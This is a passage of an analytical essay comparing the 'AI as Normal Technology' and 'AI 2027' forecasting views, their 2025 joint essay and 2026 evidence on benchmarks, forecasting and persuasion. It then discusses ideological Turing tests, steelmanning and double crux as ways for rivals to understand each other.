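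But the bundle is looser than they suggest. In the same guide, they say their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asks whether AI is normal (Thompson, 2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) account, he accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, since unemployment is below 5% and employment is rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he thinks the dangers are new enough to justify extraordinary government action. They disagreed with him about the dangers but didn't accuse him of inconsistency. They even pointed out that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI.

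Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes another mixture, which it calls "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology". In this scenario, automated research greatly accelerates AI's capabilities, but most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice, especially early on. This view is coherent as long as its holder can explain what keeps the acceleration from reaching the rest of society.

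### A scenario for 2035

The "AI 2027" team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When the team then asks about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor give no scenario, which the team considers a weakness in the "AI as Normal Technology" framework.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two reasons for declining to write a dated scenario. They think AI's social effects emerge from complex interactions between people and technology, so nobody can infer them from the technology's capabilities. They also think people's choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in "AI 2027". Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. A dated scenario would leave out the prescription, because it would present people's choices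 as already made.

Alexander tried to estimate when Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would become something more than normal. They had written that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity. Alexander noted that the two technologies arrived roughly 50 to 100 years apart and suggested, explicitly as a guess, that Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar delay in mind for AI. He wondered whether they would accept 25 years or 200. This was a real attempt to operate their model, but they had offered the comparison to explain why they gave no date.

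His argument depends little on the guess. He used it to say that people should prepare even for a distant crisis, and gave climate change, the federal debt and antibiotic resistance as cases where an earlier start would have helped. The argument works about equally well for a delay of 25 years.

Because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give scenarios, critics have less to score. Yet they can be specific about quantities in their own model. In the joint essay published by Asterisk, they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. This dated forecast conflicts sharply with the AI 2027 team's. Someone who wants to know what Narayanan and Kapoor think about 2035 would probably learn more by asking them which of today's obstacles will remain than by asking for a scenario.

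### Is recursive self-improvement the crux?

Alexander was surprised that the original essay treated his crux, recursive self-improvement, as a "sideshow", and he responded to what it does say on the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and that automation of their work would increase gradually, with no single moment of breakthrough. Alexander agrees that conformity might slow research and that progress will be continuous, but he argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast, comparing it to skiing down Mount Everest.

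These are good replies, but Narayanan and Kapoor had begun by saying that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. To change their minds, someone has to show that better AI would overcome the limits outside the laboratory.

Alexander does argue for this, though under a different heading. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of such a limit is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let unfinished cars gather experience at that rate. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He concludes that cars took decades because AI needs far more experience than people do to learn the same thing, and he expects this to improve. He therefore treats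 data efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, "less as a speed limit than a parameter".

This comes closer to a shared crux than anything either side says about self-improvement, because it turns part of a structural disagreement into something measurable. If AI learned to drive from twenty hours of practice, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their best examples. Framing the disagreement this way works less well for drug testing or economic policy, where someone has to run an experiment before there is any data to learn from. A commenter on Alexander's essay also doubted that data efficiency explains how quickly people learn, arguing that beginners on motorcycles steer correctly without being told the counterintuitive movements, so evolution may already have supplied much of the skill.

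The same news about AI research can mean different things under the two models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and won't necessarily become able to. Alexander can read the eightfold increase as an early sign of the loop he expects, while for Narayanan and Kapoor it concerns only the first of four stages.

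### Forecasting and the savannah

The third misunderstanding began with a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can race past humans as it did in chess. They named forecasting and persuasion as two areas where humans are already near the limit, because chance makes some error unavoidable. They predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

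Alexander accepts that some error is unavoidable, but sees no reason why the limit on accuracy should lie at the human level. He doubts that there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a large city. Tools also keep raising the record. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have wrongly pointed to professional pundits, and someone in 2010 to individual superforecasters. He adds that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for forecasting scores, so it would be odd if evolution had reached the maximum. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and, in a footnote, that the limit could be exactly where humans are now.

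Narayanan and Kapoor read this several times and still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed. In a section of their essay, they argue that biology does not set the limits of human ability, by which they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. They expect forecasting to improve as polling and training improve, so they see Alexander's history of better tools as support for their thesis.

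Their account of Alexander is also lopsided. They say his response focuses on biological limits, but he raises those only in one paragraph about the savannah at the end, after several on talent, methods and tools. They notice that he stresses improvement and are puzzled that he thinks this refutes them. Both sides believed that better tools make people better forecasters, and each used this as an objection to the other.

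Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting involves fairly simple calculations, so a machine gains little from doing enormous numbers of them, and a trained human team with simple software tools can get nearly all the available accuracy. Alexander still thinks a machine might get considerably more. People can test this if they agree on what counts as a simple tool. If the team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can copy the answers, and the AI could never win by much.

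### Talking, then writing together

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point, because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten of them in about a year. They find it much easier to understand people when talking to them live, and everyone can ask stupid questions because the conversation is private and edited before publication. This is only the participants' own impression. Real-time exchange isn't enough by itself, since Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued that way for weeks and often failed to understand each other.

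The joint essay of November 2025 grew out of that July's workshop on near-term disagreements. Nicholas Carlini, who attended the workshop and belongs to neither team, wrote the first draft. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then revised it until it represented all their views.

The six authors' agreement depended largely on their definition of strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", able to learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agreed that before strong AGI, AI will broadly be a normal technology, and automating part of AI research will speed up the research as a whole only moderately because something else will become the bottleneck. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.

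In the first statement, the "AI 2027" authors endorse much of Narayanan's reasoning for the period before strong AGI. In the second, Narayanan and Kapoor specify what would make their own view fail or stop being useful. This is good evidence that each team could state the other's view. They still disagree about when, and by what route, strong AGI will arrive. Only the "AI 2027" authors give median dates, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider the end of a gradual route too distant to foresee.

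They also agreed on several policies:

- nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions;
- developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers better;
- governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry;
- governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

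Some of this agreement may not last. Both teams say that alignment is unsolved and that society also needs other safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those safeguards to help manage AI's effects. The "AI 2027" team expects them to fail once AI becomes superhuman, so it considers solving alignment by then essential. Alexander had described Narayanan and Kapoor's team as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. The alliance has achieved little in Washington so far. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers.

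### Benchmarks in 2026

The two teams' shared benchmark prediction for 2027 or 2028 covered every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They said it might even hold for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported a best AI score of about 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

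The prediction is clearly doing well, though whether this result counts as matching humans depends on which set-up one accepts. Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that high scores would not mean the underlying work was easy to automate, because these benchmarks are poor measures of it. The others agreed that there is a gap between scores and real work, but they think it is smaller, and they treat scores on AI research tasks as important evidence about when AI will automate research. The same result can therefore change the dates they forecast without changing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

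One of their shared expectations has fared worse. The joint essay says that before strong AGI, AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. In May 2026, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues criticized the write-up because the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and Google had not defined what counted as human help or released the code or logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. If so, both teams underestimated how long agents could work on their own before strong AGI. The "AI 2027" authors might infer that strong AGI is closer than they thought, while Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that toy operating systems are common student projects with plenty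 of public code to imitate.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI changed attitudes more than laypeople and elite debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The canvassers also raised real donations to charity by 6.6 points over a control group, while AI raised them by between 16.6 and 26.0 points.

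Someone with Alexander's view can take this as strong evidence that professional persuaders were far from the limit of persuasion. The result doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, because the prediction concerned people acting against their own self-interest. Giving to charity costs money, but a donor who learns what the gift will achieve may be glad to have given it. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers measured, including information about a donation's impact.

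The result still weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that humans are close to the limit in persuasion generally, then made a narrower forecast about persuading people to act against their self-interest. The general claim is hard to reconcile with a machine that had nearly twice the professionals' effect on attitudes. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the canvassers had to type and worked without the teams or tools the prediction allows for. Testing the forecast as worded would mean trying to talk people into things that are bad for them, which few ethics boards would approve.

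### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems quickly got better at forecasting during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead on its questions, but projected that AI could overtake its broader community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

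Some of the companies behind these systems also report large trading profits. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Any list of the most successful traders will include lucky ones, so these profits are weaker evidence than the tournament results.

Parity is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, explains that parity means the scores are statistically indistinguishable, and compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. No entrant had to beat a trained human team using simple software. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that AI did significantly worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Experts told Alexander,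 who writes the blog, that AI probably still does worse than top superforecasters on these questions.

The way AI caught up is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought machine speed would give no decisive advantage in forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that speed is AI's main and enormous advantage, since AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the paper's writer a week. For one question, it read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. The writer has also come to think that human judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that fast research helps a machine reach the limit but not pass it. If they are right, AI scores should soon level off slightly above those of the best humans.

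In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at forecasting and a 30% chance that it will plateau near their level. He expects to find out which within a year or two. He also estimates the possible gain on a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35 and the best human team perhaps 40 to 50.

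| Assumption about the best possible AI | Score | Its average forecast for an event that will happen, when a good market gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Its lead equals that of prediction markets over simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| Its lead equals that of the best team over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Humans are as far from perfect forecasting as from perfect chess | 85 | 62% |

He calls these figures rough, and an AI did some of the arithmetic behind them. But they expose a gap in the original prediction, which set no threshold for a "meaningful" lead. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 54% scores about 0.11 bits more than one who said 50%, and a forecaster who said 62% scores about 0.31 bits more. Alexander would be excited by either lead. Narayanan and Kapoor could take the smaller one as evidence that humans were already close to the limit. Unless the two sides agree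 on a threshold beforehand, both may claim to have been right.

### The promised indicators

The joint essay ends with the two teams promising to develop measures that would show which future is coming. No joint set seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI long, messy real-world tasks and studying a few attempts closely, as an early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread. In their trial, an agent completed its task with one avoidable manual intervention. The 18 authors include Narayanan but nobody from "AI 2027".

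Such tests are better than benchmarks at showing what AI can do outside the laboratory, but they are less suited to deciding between the two models, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in capabilities. They said in 2025 that reaching a capability threshold is necessary for large effects on society but not always sufficient. Measuring how long people take to rely on AI for a kind of work after it passes such a test would be more informative.

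Another measure, suggested by a commenter on the joint essay, is whether AI needs 10 examples or 10,000 to learn to handle complex travel bookings. This tests data efficiency, which Alexander's reply to the "speed limits" depends on. A result near 10 should worry Narayanan and Kapoor more than another record score.

### RAND's remedy

A third approach starts from what people want to preserve. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is an ecosystem in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is a global security architecture that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. Predd and colleagues hope to channel polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

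Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for a centre at Fudan University, says the polarisation is between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither camp. Yuan thinks the paper's most striking idea is its limited basis for cooperation, which is that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course.

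An advantage of this approach over the joint essay is that people can adopt the goal without understanding each other's forecasts, but they will need the forecasts again when they choose policies. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because freely available models follow closely behind, and that enforcing the restrictions would give governments growing power over what people may build and publish. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. Alexander thinks such defences work against ordinary criminals, but he compares using them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on a good password against Mossad. All three want people to stay in control, but Kapoor and Narayanan fear losing that control to governments with emergency powers, while Alexander fears losing it to the AI.

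## Tests of whether people can speak for a view they reject

When Narayanan and Kapoor said that Alexander had talked past them, readers had to take their word for it. Yudkowsky likewise relied on his own judgment when he wrote that he could not pass Christiano's ideological Turing test (ITT). In a real test, people who hold the view judge the speakers without knowing which one is the impostor.

### Caplan's chat room

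The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a 2011 post on Econlib, naming it after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Paul Krugman, also an economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, disagreed and proposed a contest. He would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. Even a perfect impostor would fool only about 83% of voters, because about one in six would pick him by chance.

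Caplan thought that passing an ideological Turing test was a "genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also concluded that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This inference holds only if one side passes and the other fails. When both pass, each view has well-informed opponents, and the evidence roughly cancels out.

People can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, another libertarian, tried to argue as a liberal, and more of his readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he points out that the readers already knew he was a libertarian and were wary. He also thought he had left out much of the aggressive rhetoric they expected, which suggests some of them were judging his tone.

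### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran what they believe is the first formal version of the test. They recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of three British disputes. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

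The researchers used two pass marks. An imitation met the absolute mark if a rater who held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It met the relative mark if its rating was at least as high as the average rating of genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

| Writers | View they imitated | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine reasons | Met absolute mark | Met relative mark |
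|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remain | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leave | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

(All the ratings come from people who hold the imitated view.)

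The ratings are more informative than the pass rates. The imitations scored at most three-quarters of a point below the genuine reasons, and the vegans' imitations scored almost the same as the genuine ones. But the vegans' 71% pass rate overstates how well they did, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about genuine reasons for not being vegan, so an imitation could pass if the rater neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

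The researchers also made the impostors' task easier by rewriting every reason in the first person and removing the insults. One participant had described opponents of vaccination as idiots who think they will become magnetic. That insult would have given the writer away in Caplan's chat room, but the raters saw only a plain first-person statement of the belief.

Participants who spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. On veganism, they were less likely to meet the absolute mark. Brand and colleagues suggest that time spent may be a poor measure of the quality or variety of what people read and hear. If so, the dozens of hours that participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent on each other's arguments are weak evidence that they understood those arguments.

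People who passed thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, but with the relative mark the figures were 58% and 56%. These figures can't show whether imitating opponents makes people kinder, since kinder people may try harder at it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, turned the test into a game meant to reduce hostility.

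Americans did well in a similar test. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words on why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so some had to pretend. Both sides pretended convincingly. The sample was 1,648, according to the blog Experimental History.

The results are encouraging, but the tests were modest, since participants wrote only three short reasons or 100 words and didn't have to answer follow-up questions. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons that opponents commonly give, whether or not these were good or consistent with each other. Someone could write "institutions adapt slowly" on behalf of Narayanan without knowing what he would predict after the next model release.

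### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, took a test of purely technical questions after spending decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. He could discuss the physics with them, but he couldn't do their calculations or help to build their instruments. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), an expert set seven questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist both answered. Nine other researchers compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which man was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

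Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a second test, which he took because he suspected his knowledge had faded. One of its eight questions was how a laser ten times as powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work also took the test. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32.

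| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated him close to themselves and well above scientists from neighbouring fields. The ordinary social scientists gave everyone roughly the same score, so people who don't know a subject are poor judges of who does. General readers are probably no better at judging whether someone has stated Yudkowsky's model correctly, so the people who hold that model should do the marking.

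When he marked the answers himself, he thought the physicists had got one wrong, on why engineers might build a detector underground. His own answer had been right ten years earlier, but the physicists had since changed their minds about the main source of interference, and he had missed the change. AI forecasters change their minds faster than those physicists did. "AI 2027" changed both its dates and its model during 2025. Someone who learned the model thoroughly that April could have been giving confident, outdated answers by Christmas.

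Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, distinguishes *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk a field's language, from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do its work. He says that people with interactional expertise can make sound technical judgements, so they are not merely bluffing. Peer reviewers and managers of large scientific projects rely on it. They acquire it through long contact with specialists, who also teach them things that no paper contains. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joe Weber published a respectable-looking paper in which he claimed support for his earlier detections of gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it.

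Operating another person's forecasting model mostly takes interactional expertise. Collins could answer new technical questions without doing the calculations, and deriving a forecast from a model that people hold mainly in words is a similar task. Cotra learned a good deal of Narayanan's model in one long conversation. Numerical models also have to be run, because conversation alone can't produce the date that the AI Futures Model gives for a new set of inputs. Predicting what Lifland will say requires talking to him as well, to learn how he adjusts the model's date using his own judgement.

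The comparison is limited because Collins believed the answers he gave, whereas someone speaking for a rival must give answers they think are wrong. He showed that an outsider can learn a way of thinking without working in the field, but he did not show that an opponent can.

Opponents may still have an advantage if they live among the people they disagree with. Collins reports that blind people pretend to be sighted much better than sighted people pretend to be blind, because blind people have spent their lives talking with the sighted. Caplan similarly expected libertarian economists to beat liberal ones because the libertarians had learned the liberal view at university. Brand and colleagues looked for a similar advantage among minorities such as vegans and found none, though their task may have been too easy to reveal one.

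### Reporting an argument or improving it

Someone taking an ITT tries to report a view as its holders would, while someone steelmanning tries to improve it. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2021 debate on takeoff, argues for accurate reporting in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He thinks what someone believes is a question of fact, and that anyone who replaces the belief with a better one gets the answer wrong. He wants people to organise most arguments around learning about the subject, passing each other's ITTs and finding cruxes. He considers steelmanning a niche skill, useful in brainstorming. He doesn't care whether someone taking an ITT can copy the other side's jargon, as long as they describe its beliefs and reasoning correctly.

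He quotes Karnofsky, who finds steelmanned versions of his own arguments unsatisfying because they rarely resemble his views. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who allows people to say that they reject someone's reason but will grant the conclusion for a reason of their own. The other person may refuse the offer, because the original reason could matter later in the argument.

Zack Davis reverses these priorities in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He usually cares more about the world than about other people's models of it. He couldn't pass an ITT for believers in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't have time to learn how. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass his ITT first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He compares steelmanning to a programmer improving a colleague's suggested change before using it.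 He would ask for an ITT mainly when someone keeps misrepresenting him, or when a supposed steelman is worse than the original. One commenter thought that both skills were natural in different settings, but admitted that even after rereading the post they couldn't pass Davis's ITT well enough to state his case.

Davis is right about arguments that people can quickly check against the world. If two programmers misunderstand each other, the program will soon fail. Long-range forecasters may wait years for that sort of correction, and in the meantime they can replace a rival's model with a steelman without anyone noticing.

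Suppose someone who expects AI to transform the economy quickly tries to steelman Narayanan and Kapoor. This person finds their argument about slow institutions weak, thinking that a capable enough AI could help institutions adapt, and substitutes an argument that seems stronger, that AI makes too many mistakes for hospitals to rely on it and researchers will need decades to fix this. The conclusion is still that change will be slow, but the delay now comes from the technology, because in this person's own model nothing else could cause a long delay.

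If a company then releases a system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, the steelman implies that hospitals will adopt it within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect hospitals to take much longer to reorganise their work, retrain staff and decide who is liable for errors. When they keep their forecast, the person who built the steelman may accuse them of moving the goalposts. Readers who took the disappointment over GPT-5 as support for "AI as Normal Technology" made almost the same substitution.

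*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a harder test. To pass, people must leave out nothing relevant, avoid making the other side look irrational and hold up under long questioning by experts. They must also be able to answer every argument they would use against the view themselves. The post claims that nobody who has a knockdown argument against a view can pass. A commenter objected that people who hold a view might abandon it if they heard what a critic knows, so the critic could understand them perfectly and still fail.

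The objection seems right to me. titotal understood the "AI 2027" timelines code well enough to write a long critique of it, but he might fail this test because he would have to answer his own objections. Expert questioning is still worth keeping because it would expose someone who had only memorised three reasons.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed double crux for its workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a crux, another claim B that they also disagree about and that would settle A for both of them. The believer would give up A if B were false, and the doubter would accept A if B were true. According to Sabien's *Double Crux*, the pair have succeeded once they agree on these if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A.

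The method has five steps, shown here with two invented people, Ines and Omar.

1. Find a disagreement. Ines thinks that AI will replace most programmers at large banks by 2032, and Omar doesn't.
2. Make it specific. They agree that "replace" means that the banks employ fewer than half as many programmers as in 2026.
3. Look for cruxes, at first separately. Both write down whether, by 2029, AI will be able to maintain an old payment system for three months without human help.
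4. Imagine the answer going the other way. Ines finds that she would drop her forecast if AI failed at this. Omar imagines AI succeeding and realises he would still expect regulators to make banks keep their programmers.
5. Repeat. The payment system was a crux for Ines but not for Omar, so they start again with what regulators will allow.

Ines and Omar had been arguing about what AI can do, but the fourth step showed that Omar's forecast doesn't depend on that. Without that step, they might have waited until 2029 to learn that the evidence wouldn't change his mind.

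Even a perfect double crux doesn't shrink a disagreement by itself. If two people both think that A is true exactly when B is true, each must give A and B the same probability. If one puts A at 60% and the other puts it at 90%, they will disagree about B by the same amount. Finding the crux helps them only if B is easier to investigate than A.

Most beliefs don't rest on one crux. CFAR mentions people who have something like eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough. If each reason is independent and has an even chance of being true, the conclusion has a 36% chance of being true. Learning that one reason is true raises that probability to 50%, and learning that the reason is false lowers it to 23%, so neither answer settles whether the conclusion is true. The cruxes measured in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were much weaker than this.

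There is little evidence that double crux works. Sabien writes that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and CFAR calls the search for cruxes the weakest part of its teaching. One commenter on *Double Crux* suspected that cruxes hardly matter and that the method helps mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win.

A reader of Sabien's chapter described people who knew no medicine discussing whether a surgeon was operating correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have been reading about surgery. AI forecasters can make the same mistake if they interview each other about a subject such as hospitals and never ask anyone who runs one. Double crux also works less well between frameworks, because when people accept different kinds of evidence, the search for cruxes tends to lead back to that difference, and CFAR's five steps don't include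 a way to resolve it.

The series of calls in the Forecasting Research Institute's study is probably the closest thing to a documented double crux on AI risk. Nobody seems to have published a blind ideological Turing test between rival AI forecasters.

### Predicting a rival's probabilities

The experiments above suggest a stricter test, in which people predict a rival's probabilities on questions they haven't seen the rival answer. A neutral person would write the questions, and the rival would answer them in private. The person taking the test would guess each answer and add a sentence of reasoning. The score would be the average gap between the guesses and the rival's answers, so nobody would have to wait to see how the events turn out.

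Suppose Ines takes the test. Omar holds roughly the "AI as Normal Technology" view. Lena shares Ines's forecasts but has learned how Omar reasons. All the figures are invented.

| Event by the end of 2029 | Omar's answer | Ines's own forecast | Ines's guess at Omar's | Lena's guess at Omar's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on nearly every benchmark published in 2026 | 90% | 95% | 40% | 85% |
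| Most American hospitals let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval | 2% | 35% | 5% | 4% |
| An attacker uses AI to shut down a large hospital for a week | 45% | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Average distance from Omar's answers | | 14 points | 29 points | 6 points |

Ines knows that Omar expects slow change, so she guessed low every time. She would have done better to assume that he agreed with her about everything. Lena knows that Omar expects benchmark scores to rise quickly and hospitals to change slowly. She also knows that an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt anything. Ines could probably have passed the British experiment, since she can easily list three reasons why institutions are slow.

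Lena's guesses should therefore at least be closer to Omar's forecasts than her own forecasts are. It is also useful to compare her guesses with those of people who share Omar's view, just as the second gravitational-wave test compared Collins with real physicists. Lena passes if their guesses also miss by about six points.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people answered two versions of one question very differently, so Omar's answers will contain some noise too. Asking him the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, would show how closely he matches his own earlier answers, and nobody else can be expected to predict him better than that. Questions about rare events such as extinction need a logarithmic score, like the institute's, rather than one based on the gap in percentage points.

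Someone might also learn the pattern of Omar's answers without understanding it. Conditional questions make this harder, such as what Omar would say about jobs in 2035 if AI could already maintain a bank's payment system. The written reasons also help reveal a lack of understanding. Christiano correctly guessed which of two events Yudkowsky would expect first, but only the explanation showed that Christiano had the wrong reason.

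Some forecasters refuse to answer certain questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when people ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A rival who predicts the refusal should get credit, because knowing which questions a forecaster considers unanswerable is part of operating that forecaster's model.

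## Explanations from psychology and the philosophy of science

AI forecasters find a rival's way of thinking hard to use. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend described a similar difficulty between successive scientific theories and called it *incommensurability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the word to Greek geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both.

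In *Incommensurability*, Shapere (1998) attributes to Kuhn and Feyerabend the strong claim that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. If the concepts behind rival AI forecasts were that different, there would be little point in trying to operate a rival's model. Kuhn's later view was more modest, and its best example comes from chemistry.

### Learning the language of phlogiston

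Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with phlogiston, a substance they thought every combustible body contains and gives off as it burns. On this theory, a candle under a jar goes out because the air in the jar has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He called the gas dephlogisticated air, because air without phlogiston would have the most room for it. Antoine Lavoisier called the gas oxygen and said that burning bodies take it in.

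A modern reader can replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen", and much of what Priestley reported about it comes out true, but no modern word can replace "phlogiston". Some chemists identified it with the gas we call hydrogen, which fits some experiments with metals and acids, but burning charcoal doesn't give off hydrogen. Leaving the word out would lose the chemists' explanation of why burning and rusting are alike, and why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Kuhn argues in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that "phlogiston" belongs with old senses of "element" and "principle", and that a reader has to learn these words together because each helps to define the others.

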